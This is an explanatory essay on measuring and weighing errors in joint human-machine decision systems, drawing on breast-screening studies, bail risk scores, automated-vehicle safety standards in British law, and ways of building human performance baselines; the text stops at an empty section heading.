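# How to evaluate error in joint human-machine decision systems

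## The parts of a joint decision and the errors it can make

A joint decision system consists of a person, a machine, and a rule that combines their outputs into a decision. The person might be a radiologist reading a mammogram that software has marked, a judge who sees a risk score before ruling on bail, or a programmer who approves the commands an AI agent proposes to run. Sometimes a protocol sets the rule, for instance by requiring a second doctor to look at every scan on which the first doctor and the software disagree. Often the rule is just the habits of whoever makes the final decision.

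Evaluating a joint human-machine decision system means counting its errors and comparing them with the errors the human and the machine each make alone. The count depends on how the human and the machine divide the work and on which answer the evaluator treats as correct. It also means little until someone specifies how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

### Who decides, and whose errors get through

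In the most familiar arrangement, the machine advises and the person decides, so a recommendation can help or harm only if the person follows it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to judging news headlines, to study how people respond to advice they disagree with. People who were initially wrong switched to the machine's correct answer in only 34% of cases, while people who were initially right kept their answer against incorrect advice in 80%. These situations made up 21% and 13% of all cases respectively, so people kept their own errors despite correct advice in roughly 14% of all decisions and adopted the machine's errors in under 3%. Excluding cases where both were initially wrong, most errors in the final decisions were therefore the human's own.

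In other systems, the machine acts and the person can override it. The machine's errors then take effect unless someone notices in time, and the person can add new errors by overriding correct actions. AI coding agents have been moving toward this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and the company has made a more autonomous mode the default on several plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who stop approving each step and interrupt when something looks unusual. Anthropic notes that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that users approved requests they should have refused. Still, a system in which the person formally decides can come to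 work like one in which the machine decides.

Under routing, each case goes to one party or the other. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) described a version called "learning to defer", in which a model either predicts or passes the case on, and is trained to optimize the whole system's output rather than its own score. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of hybrid systems, distinguishes this from learning to reject, in which the designer sets the penalty for abstaining in advance. The difference matters because it can be better for the model to keep a case it handles poorly if the human would handle it worse. Only one party decides each case, and nobody else checks the decision for errors. In breast screening, several groups have tested software that clears the lowest-risk mammograms by itself. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, put the share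 it cleared at between 20% and 70%. Any cancer among those mammograms is missed, because no radiologist reads them.

In the remaining arrangement, the human and the machine judge every case independently and a rule combines their judgments. If the rule is to act when either flags a case, the system misses a case only when both miss it, but one party's false alarm is enough to trigger action. If both must flag the case, false alarms require both to be wrong, but a miss by either party is enough for the system to miss the case. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call the first rule diagnostic alertness and the second diagnostic skepticism. They point out that the first may improve accuracy where the condition is common, and the second where it is rare. Another rule, mentioned in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), is to take whichever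 answer comes with greater confidence.

Screening programmes often send disagreements to arbitration instead. Berger and colleagues tested a version of this on their ten datasets, with a second human breaking ties between the first human and the machine. It beat the advisory arrangement in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases and let through more of the machine's errors, since tiebreakers rejected a wrong machine answer only 47% of the time. The comparison recombined existing judgements, so it doesn't show how tiebreakers would behave in a working clinic. When several people take part, their order can also change the result, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets out.

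### What counts as an error

A false positive is acting when one should not have, such as recalling a healthy woman for more tests. A false negative is failing to act when one should have. In screening, these errors are called false alarms and misses. A test's sensitivity is the share of diseased patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears.

All of these depend on a reference standard, which is whatever the evaluator takes as the correct answer. *STARD 2015*, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for a method free of error.

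The choice of which cancers to count can greatly change the measured detection rate. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two human readers with one human reader plus an AI tool, using past mammograms from about 45,600 women in London. The AI arm caught 92.3% of the cancers that the original screening had found, but the same decisions caught 49.2% of all the cancers that came to light within 39 months. Before arbitration, the two human readers scored 100% on the cancers found at screening, which is not evidence of skill because those were the cancers they had found.

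In some fields, some decisions can't be checked against the right answer. When a judge detains a defendant, for example, nobody learns whether the defendant would have fled. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have the disease. The base rate, which is the share of cases in which the condition is present, is 10%. Suppose also that a human reader misses 20% of the people with the disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it, while a machine misses 30% and wrongly flags 5%.

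| | Misses (of 100 diseased) | False alarms (of 900 healthy) | All errors | Loss if a miss costs ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20 | 90 | 110 | 290 |
| Machine alone | 30 | 45 | 75 | 345 |

The machine makes fewer errors than the human, 75 against 110, so its accuracy (the share of answers that are right) is higher, at 92.5% against 89%. It raises 45 fewer false alarms but makes ten more misses. If a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the human's errors add up to 20 × 10 + 90 = 290 and the machine's to 30 × 10 + 45 = 345. Which of them does better therefore depends on how much weight each kind of error is given.

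### Weighing one error against another

The last column of the table, divided by the number of scans, is the expected loss: the average cost of errors, with each kind weighted by the harm it does. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives a formula that in words comes to this:

expected loss = (cost of a miss × base rate × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

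For the human that is 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.29 per scan, and for the machine 0.345. Each cost in the formula is net of what the right decision would have cost in the same case. (Finding a cancer also takes up a clinic appointment.)

The machine makes ten more misses than the human but 45 fewer false alarms, so their losses are equal when a miss is weighted 4.5 times as heavily as a false alarm. The human has the lower loss at any higher weight, and the machine does at any lower one.

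A change in the base rate can flip the ranking as well. Sossavi and colleagues give 0.5% as the typical cancer prevalence in European programmes that screen every two years. At that rate, 100 diseased patients come with 19,900 healthy ones, and the human raises 1,990 false alarms while the machine raises 995. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, the human's loss is now 2,190 and the machine's is 1,295. A miss would have to count as about 100 false alarms for the human to have the lower loss. These figures hold only if both parties keep the same error rates when the population changes, which is doubtful because Bossuyt and colleagues warn that sensitivity and specificity are not fixed properties of a test.

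Accuracy is the special case in which both errors carry the same weight. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain this equivalence and survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, using a language model to sort them. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure for this kind of yes-or-no prediction, and more than half of the papers used it. Flores and colleagues observe that in criminal sentencing, accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Legal tradition usually treats wrongful imprisonment as much worse, following William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If "diseased" in the example is read as "guilty" and a false positive counts ten times as much as a false negative, the human's loss is 920 and the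 machine's is 480.

The weights also affect how to set up the machine. Most such models produce a probability, and someone picks the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Flores and colleagues give the best threshold for a well-calibrated model, meaning that when it gives scans a 20% risk, about 20% of them show real disease. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model should flag every scan with more than a one in eleven chance of disease. So the machine in the example may be a poor detector, or it may be a decent one with its threshold set for different weights.

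Ten to one is only an illustration. Real programmes have to settle on a ratio, and one can sometimes work it out from what they do. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) had 21 Dutch radiologists score how suspicious each mammogram looked, then estimated what would happen if they flagged more or fewer. Flagging one percentage point more would find 0.29 extra cancers per 1,000 readings, and flagging one point fewer would lose 0.65. Keeping the current rate therefore makes sense for someone who thinks a missed cancer is about as bad as 14 to 33 false alarms. The Dutch target is to recall fewer than 2.5% of women, whereas two US studies put the best range at 7–9% and 12–14%. Some of that gap reflects differences between the programmes, so it can't all be attributed to a disagreement about values.

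Women also disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found. The *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* covers a survey of 1,018 European women, over 60% of whom would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, or almost seven false alarms per cancer found. The harm of a false alarm is also uncertain. Two European studies in the review found psychological effects three years later, while a US study found that the added anxiety had passed within a year. An evaluator who reports a single loss figure should also report the cost ratio behind it, and preferably the ratio at which the ranking reverses.

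### Better than the human, or better than both

A human-machine pair achieves augmentation when it does better than the human alone, and complementarity, which some papers call synergy, when it does better than either the human or the machine alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) states complementarity in terms of loss, requiring the pair's loss to be lower than both the human's and the machine's separate losses.

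Whether complementarity is harder to achieve than augmentation depends, again, on the weights. If all errors in the example count equally, augmentation requires fewer than 110 errors and complementarity fewer than 75. If the errors are weighted ten to one, the human does better than the machine, so both require a weighted total below 290. Whether the pair would meet these thresholds depends on the combining rule and on whether the human and machine fail on the same scans, which can't be determined from their separate error rates.

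*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) noted that many studies test only for augmentation, although most people who promote such systems have complementarity in mind. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis from the same team, found that human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average, across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the machine alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than the better of the human and the machine. Results varied widely between studies, so neither average predicts how a particular clinic or court will fare. Assistance can also make the human worse, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls impairment.

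In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) trace complementarity, where it occurs, to the human and the machine having different information or abilities. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an unskilled human and an inaccurate machine can achieve complementarity just by being less bad together than either is alone, and that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show the size of the gain or the effort it took.

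### Why a model's accuracy is not the system's accuracy

A model's accuracy describes only one input to the joint decision. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical studies in which doctors judged each case unaided, saw the machine's answer and then made a final decision. In one study, 12 radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The radiologists were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with its help. The AI was right on 284 of the readings they first got wrong, but they corrected only 46 of these. In another study, endoscopists used a real tool that was right 73% of the time. They were right 77% of the time alone and 80% with its help. Ranking the two systems by the machine's accuracy would therefore put the less accurate joint system first. The tasks and the doctors differed between the studies, so this comparison is not evidence that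 weaker machines lead to better decisions.

The same tool also produces different errors in different places in a workflow. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, assessed one commercial product in 17 workflows, with 10,889 women in a Scottish screening service. As an extra reader whose flags triggered another human look, it added 11 cancers to the 106 that routine reading had found, and raised recalls by 11.3%. As a stand-in for the second reader on scans that the first reader had also cleared, it would have found every cancer that routine reading found and no more, while cutting recalls by 12.2% and reading work by 37%. (The thresholds differed, and only the extra-reader workflow ran live.)

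Later steps can discard what the machine got right. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, the AI arm at first flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, the ones that cause symptoms between screening rounds. After pairs of human readers arbitrated, only 8.8% were still flagged. Arbitration also raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. Across all the women, it lost about 117 cancers and avoided about 3,900 false alarms, or 33 false alarms for each cancer. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose position experts had marked, the tool had pointed to the wrong spot. If all 117 count as losses, arbitration was worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

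## Choosing the standard: perfection, human performance or current practice

An evaluator who knows a system's expected loss still needs a standard to compare it with. At least six standards are possible, and a system can easily meet one and fail another, so people who agree on every number can still disagree about whether to use the system. The right standard depends mostly on whether the decision is about authorising a machine at all, replacing people with it, giving it to people as an assistant, or compensating someone it has harmed.

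### Six standards and the decisions they serve

This example uses the same 1,000 scans, with each miss counting as ten false alarms. The human, whose loss was 290, represents an average radiologist. The machine's loss was 345. If the two together miss 15 of the 100 diseased people and raise 60 false alarms, their loss is 210. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Standard | Loss in the example | Does the pair (210) meet it? | Decision it suits |
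|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | No | Compensating someone harmed |
| Average human | 290 | Yes | Replacing a broad mix of people |
| Competent human (rested, follows the protocol) | 240 | Yes | Authorising a machine |
| Best expert | 150 | No | Replacing a specialist |
| Whole existing process (two readers and an arbiter) | 170 | No | Replacing that process |
| Better of human and machine alone | 290 | Yes | Assisting a human |

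A hospital where one radiologist reads each scan should adopt the radiologist-machine pair. If a hospital uses two readers and an arbiter, it should switch to the pair only if the staff time saved is worth the extra errors.

A standard of zero error is unworkable for authorising systems, because none would meet it. In *Automated vehicles*, a consultation on safety principles for self-driving cars, the British Department for Transport (2026) says it would be unrealistic to expect them to have no collisions. Zero error makes more sense as a standard for compensation, because a patient whose tumour the system missed has lost just as much even if the system beats every radiologist in the country. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue for restitution that doesn't depend on finding someone to blame, because nobody could have foreseen some of the errors that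 machines make.

Average human performance is a suitable baseline for forecasting what happens when a machine replaces everyone, including careless people. But a regulator usually can't know whom a machine will replace, which is one reason to require the machine to perform as well as a competent human instead.

The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something close to the best-expert standard for automated lane keeping. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch authority's reference driver is good enough to enter the programme that trains driving examiners. This standard is reasonable where people would otherwise get an expert. In a clinic with no specialist, it would rule out a tool that does better than anyone the patients can see but worse than a specialist.

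If a system will replace a process, evaluators should compare it with the whole process, including its checks, as Warren and colleagues did in their London study. The last standard in the table, the threshold for complementarity, helps evaluators decide whether to keep both the human and the machine. If the law forbids the machine to decide alone, the pair only has to beat the human.

### The case for a human benchmark

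Until a machine is approved, the people it would replace continue to make errors. Suppose judges wrongly detain 100 defendants a year, and would wrongly detain only 60 if they followed a particular risk score, with no extra wrongful releases. (Selective labels make such figures hard to establish.) If a court rejects the score because 60 is too many, its judges will wrongly detain 40 more people a year than they would have with the score. In medicine and on the roads, the same kind of refusal leads to deaths that the machine would have prevented.

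The Department for Transport declines to hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than good human drivers because it expects a higher standard to slow authorisation and delay the safety gains it hopes for. It does not quantify the delay.

The argument weakens if a stricter rule would make developers improve faster. Suppose that refusing the first score would lead, after one year, to a score that produces 20 wrongful detentions a year, while accepting it would leave it in place indefinitely. Refusal would then mean 40 more wrongful detentions in the first year and 40 fewer in every later year, so the total would be lower from the third year on. Whether developers respond like this is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a company with a dozen competitors and the only supplier to a court system.

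Using human performance as the benchmark also assumes that machine and human errors are interchangeable, so that only their number matters. Critics doubt this for several reasons.

### Repeated errors and new victims

Cars running the same model tend to make the same mistakes, while human drivers each make slightly different ones. The Department for Transport's summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports a concern that self-driving cars will vary less than human drivers and so might be "consistently wrong" in certain situations.

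Suppose a city has 100 equally busy junctions, and human drivers misjudge one turn in a hundred at each. A self-driving fleet handles 99 junctions perfectly and misjudges every turn at the other. Both have an error rate of 1%. But the human mistakes affect people across the city, while the fleet's mistakes affect only people who use one junction, and they can't avoid them by waiting for a different car.

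The reply is that repeated errors are easier to find and fix. Engineers who check the fleet's records will quickly find the bad junction. They can keep the cars away from it the same day and correct every car with one update, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver overnight. This works only if someone checks the records and the correction works. In a November 2026 episode of its podcast, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the Center for Auto Safety, a US campaign group, criticised the robotaxi company Waymo for repeated mistakes around school buses. The episode notes suggest that a fleet can go on making a known mistake, but they give no error rate, so they don't show that the cars do worse than human drivers near school buses. Evaluators should therefore report error rates by type of case as well as overall, and authorisation should require continued monitoring.

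A machine that harms fewer people overall can still harm some whom the old process would not have harmed. Suppose human decisions harm 100 people a year and a machine's decisions would harm 60, 40 of whom would be harmed either way. Refusing the machine would spare the other 20 but harm 60 people whom the machine would not have harmed.

It matters whether anyone could have predicted who the 20 would be. If they could have been anyone, everybody's risk fell when the machine was introduced, including theirs, and each of them would have had reason to agree to it. If all 20 are wheelchair users whom the cars' cameras fail to recognise, wheelchair users now run a higher risk so that others can run a lower one, and the lower total doesn't justify that to them. Respondents to the call for evidence raised this example. Many wanted every group of road users to become safer, and 85% of those who answered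 the question supported a principle of equality and fairness.

The Department accepts the point but words it inconsistently. It says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but under the draft principle vehicles need only avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group, which would seem to permit a proportionate one. Either version can be combined with a human benchmark, so that each group's risk is limited as well as the average. Enforcing that limit requires separate error rates for each group.

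### Strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call a machine's error strange when it results from a change in the input that humans would not notice or would think irrelevant, and when the answer would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys about a man called Roger, who is nearly always right about which photographs show cubes but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that one such mistake would undermine confidence in everything Roger had said about cubes.

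Rathkopf and Heinrichs expect strange errors in medicine mainly where the machine chooses among many possible answers, as when it diagnoses meningitis in someone with a brain tumour. A yes-or-no question about one disease leaves little room for a radically wrong answer, so the screening examples used so far are a fairly favourable case for machines.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of every 1,000 judgements right and says that a patient can have chemotherapy, and a medical AI that gets 990 right and says the patient can't. They argue that the AI's better record doesn't settle which one to follow. People already know roughly what human experts' mistakes look like and can leave that out of the calculation, but with a machine they have to ask what kinds of mistakes it makes and how bad they are.

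An expected-loss calculation can answer part of this objection. The oncologist makes 50 errors and the AI makes ten, so the AI has the lower expected loss if its average error does less than five times as much harm. But the calculation gives no estimate of the harm from a kind of error that nobody has seen yet. Testing helps, but it can't rule such errors out. If 1,000 randomly chosen cases turn up no strange errors, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), assuming future cases resemble the tested ones.

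Existing safeguards may also miss machine errors because they were designed around human weaknesses. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) give the examples of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people slip when they do one task for too long, and hospitals, where staff count the instruments after an operation. Human mistakes cluster at the edge of someone's knowledge, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Schneier and Sanders found the language models of the time equally likely to fail on hard and easy questions, and just as confident when they were wrong. A supervisor who checks only the difficult cases, or only the ones where the machine seems unsure, would miss many such errors.

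Schneier and Sanders propose training these models to make more human-like mistakes and building checks that suit machines. One such check is to ask a model the same question several times in different words and combine the answers, which a person would soon lose patience with. They also note that some of the models' apparent weirdness is familiar, since small changes of wording can change the results of opinion polls as well as a model's answers.

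Whether a human partner helps with strange errors depends on whether that person can tell the machine is wrong. If a machine labels a cube as a hippopotamus, anyone who can see the cube will reject the label. But a doctor who has only the machine's diagnosis and an ambiguous scan may not recognize a strange error, because such an error need only look absurd to someone who knows the truth.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a rule that would admit only models whose answers never stray beyond a set distance from the truth, with experts judging what counts as close. They object that testing cannot prove a model will never stray that far, and that the rule would probably reject some accurate models in favour of less accurate ones with more ordinary failings. They conclude that people will have to accept strange errors for now, and that patients may need to be told about them before consenting to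 a machine's involvement. That seems right when the gain in accuracy is large, but an evaluator could reasonably give up a small gain for the party whose mistakes people know how to catch.

### Reasons as well as accuracy

Someone refused bail or a loan may want to know why, and without an explanation they have nothing to contest, even if the system is accurate. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions are also opaque. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard of transparency because they overestimate how transparent humans are. This is the best-known "double standard" argument in the field, but it concerns transparency, so it doesn't directly support the view that machines should be allowed as many errors as humans.

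According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more explanation of algorithms' decisions than of human ones because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* states the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, who often give reasons afterwards that don't match how they decided. The second is that, if this is so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill disputes only the second. Hill argues that people can tolerate human opacity because the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from person to person, and safe. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different goals, so an AI system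 can be as transparent as a person and still hide much more danger.

Hill cites writers who fear that a badly specified AI could destroy humanity by following its instructions in a bizarre way that no human official would. A more everyday example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues accept that machines can be biased but point out that humans are too. Hill answers that human racism is at least predictable, whereas an opaque system may discriminate, and conceal the discrimination, in new ways.

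Hill's rebuttal concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency than humans, but its argument is less sweeping. Hill concedes that there might be no relevant difference if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed as slowly as people do and that long observation had shown to be as predictable as people. A fixed version of a mammogram reader with years of monitored use comes fairly close to that description, unlike a general-purpose agent that its developer updates every few weeks. The case for extra transparency therefore has to be made system by system, partly on evidence of how each system behaves when conditions change.

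Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, but only for two kinds of situation.

Explanations are also worth having because they let people challenge a decision, even if they don't show how it was actually made. When a judge has to give written reasons, they may be a poor account of the judge's thinking, but they commit the judge to grounds that an appeal court can test. A joint decision system can meet the same demand if the person who signs the decision must state grounds that hold up without the machine's score. If the only ground is that the score was high, the person affected has no way to challenge the score, however accurate it is on average.

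### How people judge the same act by a human and a machine

Public reactions also create pressure for a stricter standard. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning in Toulouse, describes dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans reacted to scenarios that could feature either a human or a machine. In one, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave. In another, a tsunami warning fails to reach a coastal town. Hidalgo's team presented the same act both ways, which let them compare reactions to a machine with reactions to a human, when people might otherwise compare the machine with perfection.

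People were less forgiving of machines when the harm was accidental, especially when someone was physically hurt. To find out why, the team built a statistical model that predicted how morally wrong people thought an act was from how harmful and intentional they thought it was. Perceived wrongness rose almost entirely with harm when a machine acted, but with harm multiplied by intention when a human did, so a disastrous accident caused by a human scored fairly low. Hidalgo concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, which is different from simply favouring humans.

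These findings don't show that machines should meet a stricter standard, because the participants rated how wrong imagined acts were and did not say how many errors they would accept from a machine in exchange for some benefit. Expected loss is a measure of harm that leaves out intention, so using it means judging both humans and machines roughly as Hidalgo's participants judged machines. The findings also suggest that complaints and public anger will overstate a machine's share of the accidents.

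Regulators may still have a practical reason to consider public reaction. Several respondents to the British call for evidence argued that the public would not accept self-driving cars unless they were much safer than human drivers, and the Department cites a survey finding that a higher standard could significantly increase support. If one early crash could turn the public against a technology that would save lives, a stricter standard at the start might save more lives in the long run. An evaluator who relies on this argument should state that it is a political forecast.

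### "Careful and competent" drivers in British law

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain is better with these vehicles than it would otherwise be. The first aim is a competent-human standard, while the second compares the roads with and without the vehicles, so it is closer to a comparison with the whole existing process.

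A car can meet one of these two aims and fail the other. Suppose careful drivers have six crashes per million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted drivers have 46 and do a tenth of the driving, so the average is ten. A self-driving car with eight crashes per million miles is safer than the average but less safe than a careful driver. Replacing a typical mix of drivers with this car would cut the crash rate from ten to eight, but replacing only careful drivers, such as good taxi drivers, would raise it from six to eight. Under the first aim, the car would be kept off the road even where it would reduce crashes. A car that matched careful drivers could still fail the second aim if it drew passengers away from a safer form of travel.

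The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, consulted on three options for how safe self-driving cars should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All the respondents wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general but otherwise disagreed, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers. When ministers in the last government proposed the first option, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

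The Department for Transport explains in the draft principles of June 2026 that "average drivers" include people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired, as well as people who can drive well but don't always bother. Matching "careful and competent" drivers is therefore a higher standard than matching average ones, and the Department expects it to improve safety. Participants in six public workshops became more willing to accept the phrase "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than average, although many still found it vague.

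The Act would have allowed an even higher standard, and some respondents wanted one. They argued that "careful and competent" implied accepting the current number of deaths, which is a little unfair, since that number includes deaths caused by careless and drunk drivers. Their other objection, that the standard was unambitious for machines that don't get tired, is stronger. The Department answers that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that most of the behaviours respondents listed for it were ones they had already listed for careful and competent driving. It also wants to match a planned United Nations regulation on automated driving, which uses almost the same phrase and could take effect in early 2027.

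The draft turns the phrase into ten principles about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adjusting to the weather and staying within the conditions the vehicle was designed for. It sets no target for crashes because, according to the Department, deployments will be too small for some time to yield statistically significant results, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and crash figures become available only after the authorisation decision. If developers compare a vehicle with human drivers, those drivers should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and the places and circumstances should be comparable.

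In effect, the Department assumes that if each vehicle drives like a careful and competent driver in tests, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer overall. Repeated and strange errors are a problem for that assumption, because a car can pass every test without fault and still fail at a junction it wasn't tested on. The Act's annual review of how the vehicles perform on the road is supposed to catch the errors that the tests miss.

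The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, according to Bourne's briefing for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its response yet. ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) the day after the consultation closed. It supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee said in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that it was unconvinced that safety claims from US cities would apply to London's complex roads. It also noted that the public wants more reassurance about driverless vehicles.

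The transport minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would receive the final statement in 2027. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses have approved the statement.

Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxis on 3 September, under the ordinary rules for private hire cars. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible, even while the software drives. A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless trials since May, but by early September no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage.

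The cars now on London's streets are joint decision systems, but the draft principles concern what the vehicle can do by itself. They also leave out the handover of control from a self-driving car to a person, which the Department intends to cover elsewhere. A car that drives less well than a careful driver might still make such a driver safer, but the person at the wheel might stop paying attention if the car drives as well as a careful driver.

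### What an adviser changes

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that a machine should not be assessed as if it were the only safeguard when a person is also looking for hazards. The paper criticises the conclusion drawn from LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. Zhou and colleagues, who created the test, concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy in laboratories, especially for designing experiments or running them autonomously, because none exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. But if a researcher is also checking, a hazard gets through only when both the researcher and the model miss it. A model that catches two hazards in three can therefore still help by catching some that the researcher misses.

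Radpour evaluates a machine by how much safer it makes the whole system. This means comparing the existing process with and without the machine, and measuring which hazards the people and the machine each catch, how often both miss the same one, and whether people act on the warnings. Radpour expects the gain to be largest when people are tired or absorbed in a task, because a machine doesn't lose concentration as they do. As an example of such gains elsewhere, Radpour cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% after doctors received AI support.

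The argument is persuasive for a machine that only adds warnings, but it depends on people heeding them, and in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people mostly did not. Radpour acknowledges this problem, and also that the most dangerous case is a person deferring to a wrong answer. Yet the paper assumes that an advisory machine's errors stay largely unrelated to human lapses, and it presents no original measurements to support this. It also treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience, although a laboratory that gets fifty pointless warnings a day may soon start ignoring warnings.

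The dispute over the 70% threshold depends partly on the model's role. If a researcher plans an experiment and the model looks for hazards, the model's score alone is little evidence of whether the laboratory is safer. If the model plans the experiment, it can introduce a hazard that the researcher then has to catch. Zhou and colleagues were worried mainly about the second arrangement, where a threshold for the model alone is easier to defend. Even then, whether 70% is the right figure depends on how many dangerous plans the researcher would stop and how many they would have written without help.

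## Measuring human error so that the comparison is fair

All six standards in the previous section except zero error require an estimate of how often people make mistakes. This rate is usually harder to measure for people than for machines. An evaluator can run a model on 10,000 stored cases overnight, but people get tired, charge for their time and differ from one another. Records of their past work also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed or reported.

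### Building the benchmark

The evaluator first has to choose which people to measure, and the right choice depends on the decision. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, because its aim is to compare AI with humanity in general. A hospital considering an AI mammogram reader would learn almost nothing from that sample, because it needs to know how well radiologists read mammograms.

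*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, uses 24 specialists. Its developers paid each one to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two specialists attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. This baseline resembles the best-expert standard, but it gets harder to beat as more people try. If each specialist has an independent 50% chance of solving a task, the best of two attempts will succeed 75% of the time and the best of three 87.5%.

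People and machines should get the same cases, instructions, information, tools and time. The *TasteVal* specialists had the same computing budget, deadline and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, since those were the skills being compared. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let its 424 participants consult the internet or AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. Some people in its "human" baseline may therefore have used AI, so a human-machine pair that fails to beat that baseline might still beat people who work alone.

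Testing humans and machines under identical conditions isn't always the right comparison. If radiologists normally see a patient's earlier scans and the machine doesn't, taking those scans away gives a fair test of which reads a single image better. But it also makes the radiologists perform worse than they do at work, so a hospital considering replacing them also needs to measure their error under normal working conditions.

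Human and machine errors need the same definition, and in driving most of the difficulty lies in meeting this requirement. The evaluator should also report the spread between people as well as the mean. Suppose five radiologists miss 8, 12, 18, 25 and 37 of the same 100 cancers. They miss 20 on average, so a machine that misses 15 beats the average radiologist, but a clinic that replaced either of the best two with the machine would miss more cancers. Burnell and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of people whom the system outperforms, which here is 60%. With only five people, that percentage is very uncertain.

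### Matching miles and crashes

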